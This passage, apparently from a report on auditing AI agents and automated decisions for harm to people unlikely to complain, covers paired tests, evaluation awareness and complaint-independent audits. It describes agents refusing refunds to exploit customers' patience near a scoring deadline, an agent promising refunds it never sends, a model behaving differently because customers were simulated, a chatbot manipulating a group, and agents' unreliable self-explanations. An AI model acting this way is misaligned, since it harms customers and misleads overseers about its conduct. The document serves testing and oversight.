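The formula treats the two groups as unrelated. A paired test often needs fewer cases, because the two versions of a request share everything that makes it easy or hard to decide. Suppose the agent refunds both customers in 68% of pairs, neither in 18%, only the impatient customer in 12%, and only the patient one in 2%. The refund rates are still 80% and 70%, but about 110 pairs are now enough.

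McNemar's test, the standard method for pairs, uses only the pairs in which the two customers got different results. In this example, 110 pairs would typically contain about 13 that favour the impatient customer and 2 that favour the patient one. If the sign made no difference, a split of 15 pairs at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The number of pairs needed depends on how consistently the agent decides each request, so a developer who doesn't know this should plan for 290 pairs and run a small trial first.

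Testing an agent on many different requests is more informative than repeating a few requests many times. Ten runs of 29 requests produce 290 results, but results for the same request tend to be similar. If their correlation is 0.5, the 290 results estimate a refund rate only about as precisely as 53 independent results would. The 29 requests might also all concern the same kind of product, such as kettles, so the results may not apply to other products.

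Testing more signs and outcomes raises the risk of a false alarm. Three signs and three outcomes make nine comparisons, and if these are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 37%. The developer can choose one main comparison in advance and treat the others as leads to follow up, or it can divide the 5% by nine. Dividing by nine raises the number of cases needed in the 80% and 70% example from 290 to about 480 in each group.

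An agent may treat people unequally even if a test finds no significant difference. If the agent paid exactly 75% of 290 patient customers and 75% of 290 impatient ones, and the cases were unrelated, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from −7 to +7 percentage points. A company that considers a gap of 5 points unacceptable would need more cases to rule one out. It should choose that limit before seeing the results, when it is less tempted to pick a convenient one.

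### Cases near the end of the agent's horizon

An agent's time horizon is the period over which it is scored. In the vending simulation it is one year, so a customer who stops buying after the year ends cannot affect the score. A customer service agent might have a target that resets each quarter, or a score that depends only on how each conversation ends.

Suppose an agent maximizes profit up to a fixed date, a refund costs £20 and every customer brings in £3 a month. An impatient customer who is refused a refund leaves immediately. A patient one has a 20% chance of leaving, so the expected loss from refusing is only 60p a month.

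| Months left | Expected loss from refusing the impatient customer | Expected loss from refusing the patient customer | Most profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | £120 | £24 | Pay both |
| 10 | £30 | £6 | Pay only the impatient customer |
| 5 | £15 | £3 | Refuse both |

In a paired test set 40 months before the deadline, the agent would appear fair and generous. In one set 5 months before, there would again be no gap between customers, but only because the agent refuses everyone. Only cases set between those times would show that it exploits customers' patience. Testers should therefore spread the cases over the whole period and measure how often the agent pays, as well as the difference between customers.

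Tests should also include harms that appear only after scoring stops. In the last week of a quarter, an agent could promise a refund within ten working days, close the conversation with the customer satisfied, and never send the money. A patient customer would be slower to chase it. Other examples are a price that rises after an introductory period and a contract whose final delivery comes too late for the other side to respond to a breach. The dates should appear where the agent would normally see them, such as in the customer's record. Telling the agent in its instructions that only three days of scoring remain would make the test much less realistic.

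### Avoiding signs of a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is in a test. Anthropic assessed it before releasing Opus 4.6. It can distort results in either direction, so a tester cannot assume that an agent that suspects a test will behave better than usual. Fable 5 took the fact that its customers were simulated as a reason not to pay, which could make it look worse than it would be with real people. Opus 4.8 sometimes considered how it might be punished in the simulation for bad behaviour, which could make it look better.

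Many of the clues that an agent is being tested are easy to remove. Invented customers often have improbable names, round sums and order numbers that the company's database would never produce. Obvious moral traps and tools that fail every time are also suspicious. The agent should never see two versions of the same request in one session. Test cases should arrive among ordinary work, because a hundred refund requests in a row would be odd for an agent that normally handles deliveries too.

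Realistic test cases are best drawn from real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated deployment of the model on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A company could similarly replay old customer conversations up to the point where someone had to decide on a refund, change one sign of how patient the customer is, and let the new agent take over. The customer's later replies would have to be simulated, since the real customer was answering somebody else.

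To check whether any clues remain, the tester can give the agent a mixture of real and test conversations and ask it to sort them. If it is right about half the time, the test conversations probably look real. The tester can also search the agent's reasoning for words like "simulation", but an agent may detect a test without mentioning it there.

Another check is to tell the agent, in a random half of the cases, that the customers are simulated. If its refund rate differs between the two halves, its behavior depends on whether it thinks the customers are real, and results from any test it might recognize as a test are unreliable. If the rate is the same, the agent may treat simulated and real people alike, or it may have suspected a test in both halves. The result is therefore reassuring only if the agent also failed to sort real conversations from simulated ones.

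Using real customers would remove the doubt. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models think up businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. But any misconduct would harm real customers, and several of the businesses on the benchmark's page had made four sales or fewer, far too few to compare refund rates.

A company can get some of the realism of live use without the harm by running the agent alongside its staff. The agent proposes a decision on each live request, but an employee who has not seen the proposal makes the real one, so nobody loses a refund because of the agent. Real requests do not come in identical pairs, however, so the company would also have to give the agent altered copies of them, without acting on its answers to the copies.

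## Auditing a system in use without relying on complaints

Once a system is in use, complaints are the easiest evidence to collect about how it treats people, but they can mislead about which group it treats worse. Suppose an insurer receives 5,000 valid claims from each of two groups and wrongly refuses 5% of the vocal group's claims and 15% of the quiet group's. People in the vocal group complain about 40% of these refusals, and people in the quiet group about 2%. The insurer then receives about 100 complaints from the vocal group and 15 from the quiet group, although it wrongly refused three times as many of the quiet group's claims.

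| | Vocal group | Quiet group |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrongful refusals | 250 | 750 |
| Complaints | 100 | 15 |
| Wrongful refusals without a complaint | 150 | 735 |

A manager who counts complaints will see nearly seven times as many from the vocal group, although the quiet group suffers three times as many wrongful refusals. If the insurer pays everyone who complained, 885 wrongful refusals will remain, 735 of them in the quiet group.

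A fairly small random sample would correct the impression that complaints give. An auditor who reviewed 200 valid claims from each group would expect to find about 10 wrongful refusals in the vocal group and 30 in the quiet one. The 95% confidence interval for the gap would be wide, from about 4 to 16 percentage points, but would leave little doubt that the quiet group is worse off.

Complaints can still reveal some harm. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) proposes testing whether a group's share of complaints exceeds its share of the population by a chosen factor. Here the quiet group makes half the claims but only 13% of the complaints, so the test would flag the vocal group. But if a group known to complain rarely were overrepresented among complaints, that would be strong evidence of harm.

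### How to run the audit

1. Record the burdens of everyone the system affects, such as prices, waits, refusals and repeated calls. Include people who gave up before getting a decision.
2. Draw a random sample of decisions, whether or not anyone contested them.
3. Have qualified people decide those cases again without knowing what the system decided or whether anyone complained.
4. Compare outcomes between people who have equal need but differ in how likely they were to complain.
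5. Trace any gap to its cause, and look for other people whom the same cause affected.
6. Repeat the audit after every change to the model, its instructions or its targets.

*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) is a good example of sampling and re-deciding. It found that 13% of refused prior authorization requests met Medicare's rules. The inspector general obtained a list of every refusal that 15 large insurers had issued in one week, then randomly selected 250 refused prior authorization requests and 250 refused bills. Coding experts checked each case against the rules the insurer had cited, and passed it to a physician if it depended on medical need. If the physician thought the treatment was necessary, a panel of three physicians discussed the case and reached a joint decision.

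Only 3% of the refused requests for approval had been wrongly refused and then approved within three months, so roughly three-quarters of the wrongful refusals still stood. Yet insurers had reversed every wrongful refusal in the sample that someone appealed, so an audit of appeals alone would have missed most of the harm. Medicare's administrators also review samples of refusals each year, but they don't calculate an error rate, so their audits can show that an insurer makes mistakes but not how often.

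More recent figures show how little appeals reveal about refusals that nobody appeals. In June 2024, patients and their doctors appealed 18% of refused admissions to skilled nursing facilities, and insurers overturned 95% of the refusals appealed, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). For naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary in the nH Predict lawsuit, the overturn rate was 97%. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 17% of all the refusals were wrong (0.18 × 95%). If every unappealed refusal was also wrong, the share would be 99%. To narrow that range, an auditor would have to review a sample that includes unappealed refusals.

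The reviewers in 2022 knew that every case was a refusal and began with the insurer's stated reason, so the review was not blind. The review also required three physicians for a finding against the insurer on medical grounds but usually only one for a finding in its favour, which may have made the 13% too low. An auditor can avoid both problems by mixing approved requests into the sample, removing the decision and the reason from each file, and giving every case the same number of reviewers.

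Including approved requests also makes it possible to compare people with equal need. Suppose each group makes 1,000 requests, half of them valid:

| | Vocal group | Quiet group |
|---|---|---|
| Valid requests refused | 25 of 500 | 50 of 500 |
| Invalid requests refused | 100 of 500 | 200 of 500 |
| Share of refusals that were wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Share of valid requests refused | 5% | 10% |

An auditor who reviewed only refusals would find the same error rate in both groups, although the insurer is twice as likely to refuse a valid request from a quiet person.

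Reviewers make mistakes too, and these tend to make groups look more alike. Suppose 5% of one group's refusals and 15% of another's are wrong. If reviewers miss a tenth of the wrongful refusals and mark 5% of the correct ones as wrong, they will report error rates of about 9% and 18%. Having two reviewers judge some of the same cases independently gives a rough idea of how reliable they are.

To compare people by **complaint propensity**, the auditor has to predict it from information that existed before the decision. A model trained on raw complaints could not distinguish people who complain readily from people the company treats badly, so the auditor should train it on cases that reviewers found equally wrong. If there are only a few hundred cases, they may include too few complaints to train a model. The auditor may then do better to separate people who have ever contested a decision from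 people who have had reason to and never did.

If quiet people are rare, the auditor should sample them at a higher rate, then weight the results by each group's share of customers. Suppose quiet people make up a tenth of customers, and the auditor reviews 200 of their cases and 200 from everyone else. If the error rate is 15% for quiet people and 5% for everyone else, the overall rate is 6% (0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 5%). A plain average of the sample would give 10%.

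A system can also treat groups almost equally and still be arbitrary. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) tested language models that decided what customers should get after a complaint. Complaints written in the style of older, better-educated or better-off people received slightly more generous remedies, but rewording the same complaint often changed whether the model awarded money. The paper recommends reporting average gaps between groups separately from this instability. An auditor can measure the instability by rewording each sampled case several ways and running every version.

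Tracing the cause of an error can help many people outside the sample. In one of the inspector general's cases, an insurer had refused a $108 bill for physical therapy because its software had picked the wrong taxpayer number for the clinic. The insurer found the fault after the inspector general asked for the file, and reported that it might have affected 163 other bills. In other cases the cause was a policy. Retraining staff would not have stopped one insurer from refusing a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome, because its policy ruled out a walker for anyone who had received a cane within the past five years, a limit that Medicare's rules don't contain.

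An auditor with too little time should review fewer cases but review them properly. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) simulated a triage service run by AI agents, with an auditor checking their decisions. Overall, 30% of biased outcomes were neither flagged by an agent nor caught by an audit. The share was 18% when the auditor had enough capacity and 44% when it could review only one case per round. The overloaded auditor reviewed about two-thirds of the cases instead of all of them, but judged those about as accurately. Reviewing the riskiest decisions first, such as refusals, recovered most of the lost coverage. But cases picked for their risk can't give an error rate for the whole system, so the auditor should always spend some time on a random sample.

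### Who does it and what they can see

A company's own auditors know its systems and can repeat the audit every month, but they may be reluctant to embarrass the people who pay them. Outsiders are more independent but usually see less. Staff can sensibly run the routine checks while an outsider draws the sample and re-decides part of it, because the company should never choose the cases. A manager's signed attestation, such as the ones insurers once gave the FCA, is not a substitute for an audit.

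Even an auditor with legal powers depends on the records it receives. The inspector general chose the cases but could not check whether the insurers had held back relevant files.

Privacy law affects who is in the sample. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies in the EU and in a similar form in the UK, consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data. An auditor who relies on consent will mostly study people who answer letters, and will miss many of those who are unlikely to complain. The audit of Uber through drivers' access requests had this weakness, because the drivers had volunteered. Instead of seeking consent, a regulator can often use its legal powers, and a company may be able to rely on its legitimate interest in checking its own decisions. Using health or ethnicity data requires a further justification.

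Reviewers rarely need names. The auditor should keep the complaint-propensity scores private, because a company could use them to choose whom to overcharge.

Some data also arrive late. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) examined patients whose race was recorded only after their care, and found that these delays can distort measured gaps between groups. It warns that providers could exploit the delay, even unintentionally, to get better audit results. An auditor should therefore recalculate earlier results as the missing data come in, and report how many people were missing the first time.

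### Averages that hide a small group

The 2026 report on nursing facilities found that insurers refused 12% of requests overall, but 40% of those from people who already lived in nursing homes and 11% of those from everyone else. The residents made so few requests that their refusals hardly affected the overall rate. Some of the difference may be legitimate, since a nursing home already provides some care. The HHS Office of Inspector General has recommended that Medicare's administrators find out the reasons for it.

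Audit rules can make this problem worse. New York City requires companies that use automated hiring tools to publish results by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. But *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) points out that the rules for implementing the law let auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In an audit of 10,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 190. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot learned to manipulate a group that made up only a slightly larger share of the total.

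A rate based on 20 people is mostly noise, but sampling more of a small group's cases or combining several months of data would be better than leaving the group out. If neither is possible, the report should at least give the group's size and a confidence interval.

### Complaint channels that become harder to use

In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) forwards people's complaints to financial companies and publishes many of them. Complaints about credit reports rose from roughly 150,000 in 2019 to more than five million in 2025, according to *The Bureau Moves to Clean Up a Complaint System* (Goodwin, 2026), a law firm's summary. In June 2026 the CFPB said that, without changes, it could not rely on its complaint data to reflect consumers' experiences.

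The bureau had already added obstacles in February. People now see a notice that they must first dispute an error with the credit reporting agency, and must not complain to the bureau until more than 45 days have passed and the dispute is over. Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal* reports that they must also sign an attestation. In *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (NCLC, 2026), a consumer law group calls the required statements onerous and legally dubious.

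The bureau had to respond to what it says was abuse of the system. But the new steps will probably also deter some people with real errors on their credit reports, particularly those who were already unsure about complaining. If complaints then fall, credit reporting will appear to have improved.

An auditor can tell whether complaints fell because there were fewer wrongful decisions or because complaining got harder by dividing the number of complaints by the number of wrongful decisions estimated from a random sample. In the opening example, there are 115 complaints for 1,000 wrongful refusals. If the insurer introduces a longer form and complaints drop to 60 while the sample still points to about 1,000 wrongful refusals, the form has deterred people from complaining. Counting complaints that people started but never finished also helps. A chatbot can have the same effect as a long form,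 and in 2023 the CFPB warned that badly deployed chatbots can stop bank customers from resolving problems.

### Costs moved to something nobody measures

A company that has to improve one number can let another get worse. Under a British scheme overseen by the communications regulator Ofcom, broadband companies pay customers for each day a repair is late. In the scheme's first year, the payments stopped when the company recorded the fault as fixed, even if the fault soon came back. On average, customers had to contact their provider again for roughly one fault in ten.

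Under the scheme's code, companies were supposed to treat a fault that returned within 48 hours as if it had never ended. But most were not yet doing this when Ofcom's *Improving compensation for landline and broadband customers* reviewed the scheme in August 2020. Until they did, closing faults too early would have made a company's repair times look better and reduced what it owed.

To detect this, an auditor can follow a random sample of people, rather than cases, for several months and add up everything each person went through. Someone with three "two-day" faults in a row has been without a connection for most of a week. The auditor should also check on others who could be bearing the burden, such as a patient's relatives or the staff of another department.

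### Explanations from the agent itself

A November 2026 study gives auditors a reason not to simply accept an AI agent's explanation of why it refused a refund, even though that explanation is easy to get. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had 800 agents play a foraging game that 764 people had played before. Players chose among nine places, where richer rewards came with a higher risk of attack by a predator. They played 120 rounds alone and then 60 with a partner. Each pair foraged at the midpoint between its two choices and shared the result, and both players then said how much of the credit or blame was theirs.

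People who gave more weight to their partner's results when choosing were also less inclined to claim credit and pass on blame. This link was weaker among agents, and it disappeared once the researchers controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were. An agent's account of who was responsible was therefore almost useless for predicting how far it would go to accommodate its partner. Okada and colleagues caution against relying on such accounts for oversight.

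The study used only one model, Llama-3.3-70B, which is now old, and it asked for ratings of responsibility rather than reasons for a refusal. The link was not strong among people either, with a correlation of −0.25, so a manager's account would deserve some suspicion too. But the result fits how the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues justified its harmful answers.

An agent's explanation is still useful because the auditor can test it. If the agent says it refused a refund because the receipt was missing, the auditor can add a receipt to a copy of the case and run it again, as in a paired test. If the agent still refuses, the missing receipt was not the whole reason.

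### Making it less necessary to complain

Audits find people whom a system has already harmed. Some other measures make it matter less whether a person objects. How much these measures help people who are unlikely to complain depends largely on what those people still have to do.

| Measure | What the person still has to do |
|---|---|
| Automatic compensation | Nothing, if the company's own records show the failure; otherwise report it once |
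| Automatic review of refusals | Make the original request |
| Cancellation as easy as purchase | Notice the problem and decide to leave |
| AI tool that appeals | Suspect that the decision is wrong and ask for help |
| AI tool that switches providers | Set it up once |

**Automatic compensation** has the best evidence. Under Ofcom's scheme, which began in April 2019, telecoms companies pay customers for late repairs, missed appointments and delayed installations without waiting for a claim. Before the scheme began, Citizens Advice found that only 15% of people who complained to their telecoms provider received any money, compared with 30% in other essential services. The first five companies in the scheme paid over £20.7 million in the second half of 2019. Ofcom had estimated that all providers together previously paid about £8 million every six months.

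The scheme is voluntary. Vodafone, EE and Plusnet had not joined by August 2020, but Ofcom now lists all three among the scheme's ten members. ISPreview's *Ofcom Raise UK Consumer Compensation Payments for Broadband ISP Woes* (2026) reports that companies made about a million payments in 2024, worth over £63 million, and that a late repair now costs a company £10.34 a day. It adds that the payments contribute to higher bills and that the cost of taking part discourages smaller providers from joining.

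Much of the extra money has probably gone to people who would never have asked for it, but this can't be proved from the totals, which don't show who received it. The scheme still misses some customers who don't complain. Someone whose connection fails has to report it before the delay starts to count. A company also owes nothing if the customer prevents the repair, which can include not taking the first available appointment. That exception is likely to exclude people who can't easily take a morning off work.

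Compensation does not remove the incentive to serve vocal customers first, either. Suppose each complaint costs a company £20, and a day's delay has a 40% chance of producing a complaint from one customer and a 10% chance from another. Repairing the line a day sooner saves the company £8 for the vocal customer and £2 for the quiet one. If the company also owes each customer £10.34 in compensation per day of delay, the savings are £18.34 and £12.34. Compensation pays the quiet customer for the wait and gives the company more reason to hire another engineer, but that engineer will still visit the vocal customer first.

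**Automatic review** would send every refusal to a second decision-maker, even if the patient doesn't appeal. The evidence for it is indirect. In the 2022 sample, about 10 in every 100 refusals were wrong and still in force after three months, so reviewing all 100 might correct up to 10 more. Medicare does something like this at a later stage, when an independent body reviews refusals that an insurer has upheld on appeal, but this doesn't help patients who never make the first appeal. The second decision-maker must be independent, because a second copy of the same model is likely to repeat the first one's mistakes.

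Easy cancellation helps people who already want to leave, but the small rise in customers turning off auto-renewal under the FCA's rules suggests that it does little for everyone else.

### AI tools that object for people

AI makes it much easier to write a complaint, and it seems to improve the outcome. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, analysed more than 1.1 million complaints to the CFPB. The share that AI had probably written or edited rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT to 9.8% in March 2024. Companies granted some form of relief for 49.3% of these complaints, compared with 39.9% of those probably written without AI.

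People who use AI may differ from those who don't, so Shin and colleagues also compared neighbourhoods by internet access and by the share of residents who speak another language at home, both of which predict AI use. If these features affect relief only through AI use, the comparison isolates the effect of AI, which they estimated at 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). That assumption can't be proved, but neither feature was significantly linked to relief before ChatGPT existed. In experiments with 1,010 participants, complaints with the same facts did better when AI had improved the wording.

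The people who gained were often disadvantaged. Those who used AI would otherwise have been less likely to get relief, and early use was concentrated in areas with more language barriers. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern by education. By the third quarter of 2024, AI had helped to write about 20% of complaint text in less-educated areas and 17% in others. But the share was higher in highly urban areas (18%) than elsewhere (11%).

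Both studies include only people who complained. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) reports a British survey of people at an earlier stage, 1,428 people who had had a legal dispute in the past two years. Of these, 233 had discussed it with a chatbot, and they were more often young, male and employed. AI use is apparently far higher among people who go to court without a lawyer. Tomlinson and Meers's *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?* (2026) quotes Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior English judge, as saying that almost all of them now use it. Both figures could be right if people who are ready to act are also the ones who turn to AI.

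AI seems to help people who complain ineffectively more than people who don't complain at all. In an earlier example, a customer for whom objecting costs £20 in time and trouble, and who expects a one in four chance of success, puts up with any loss below £80. If AI cuts that cost to £5 and raises her chance of success by 6.9 percentage points, she will object to any loss above about £16. But if she doesn't know she is overpaying, the tool makes no difference.

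A tool that switched providers automatically could help her, because it would compare prices at every renewal whether or not she suspected anything. Such tools could also make things worse for people without them. An insurer's retention model would soon identify which customers had the tools, and the insurer could offer those customers low prices while charging the rest more.

Organizations may also respond to a surge in AI-written requests by making requests harder to submit. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases in which officials or other credible sources blamed AI for a surge in the number or complexity of requests to government. Some German social courts, for example, attributed most of a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims. These cases don't establish how much of any surge AI caused, since demand rises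 for many reasons.

In 14 of the 84 cases, governments responded by adding obstacles. Japanese authorities blocked some comments on an energy plan by internet address, and Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. Obstacles are quick to introduce and usually work, but they deter poorer and less digitally skilled people most. They may also make complaining harder for people who never used AI to do it.

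In 21 cases, governments instead used AI tools to help process the requests. Schmitz and colleagues also suggest redesigning services, which could include paying some benefits without an application. That would reach people who never apply, but it often needs new laws and can take years. The 13 redesigns in their collection were all minor changes.
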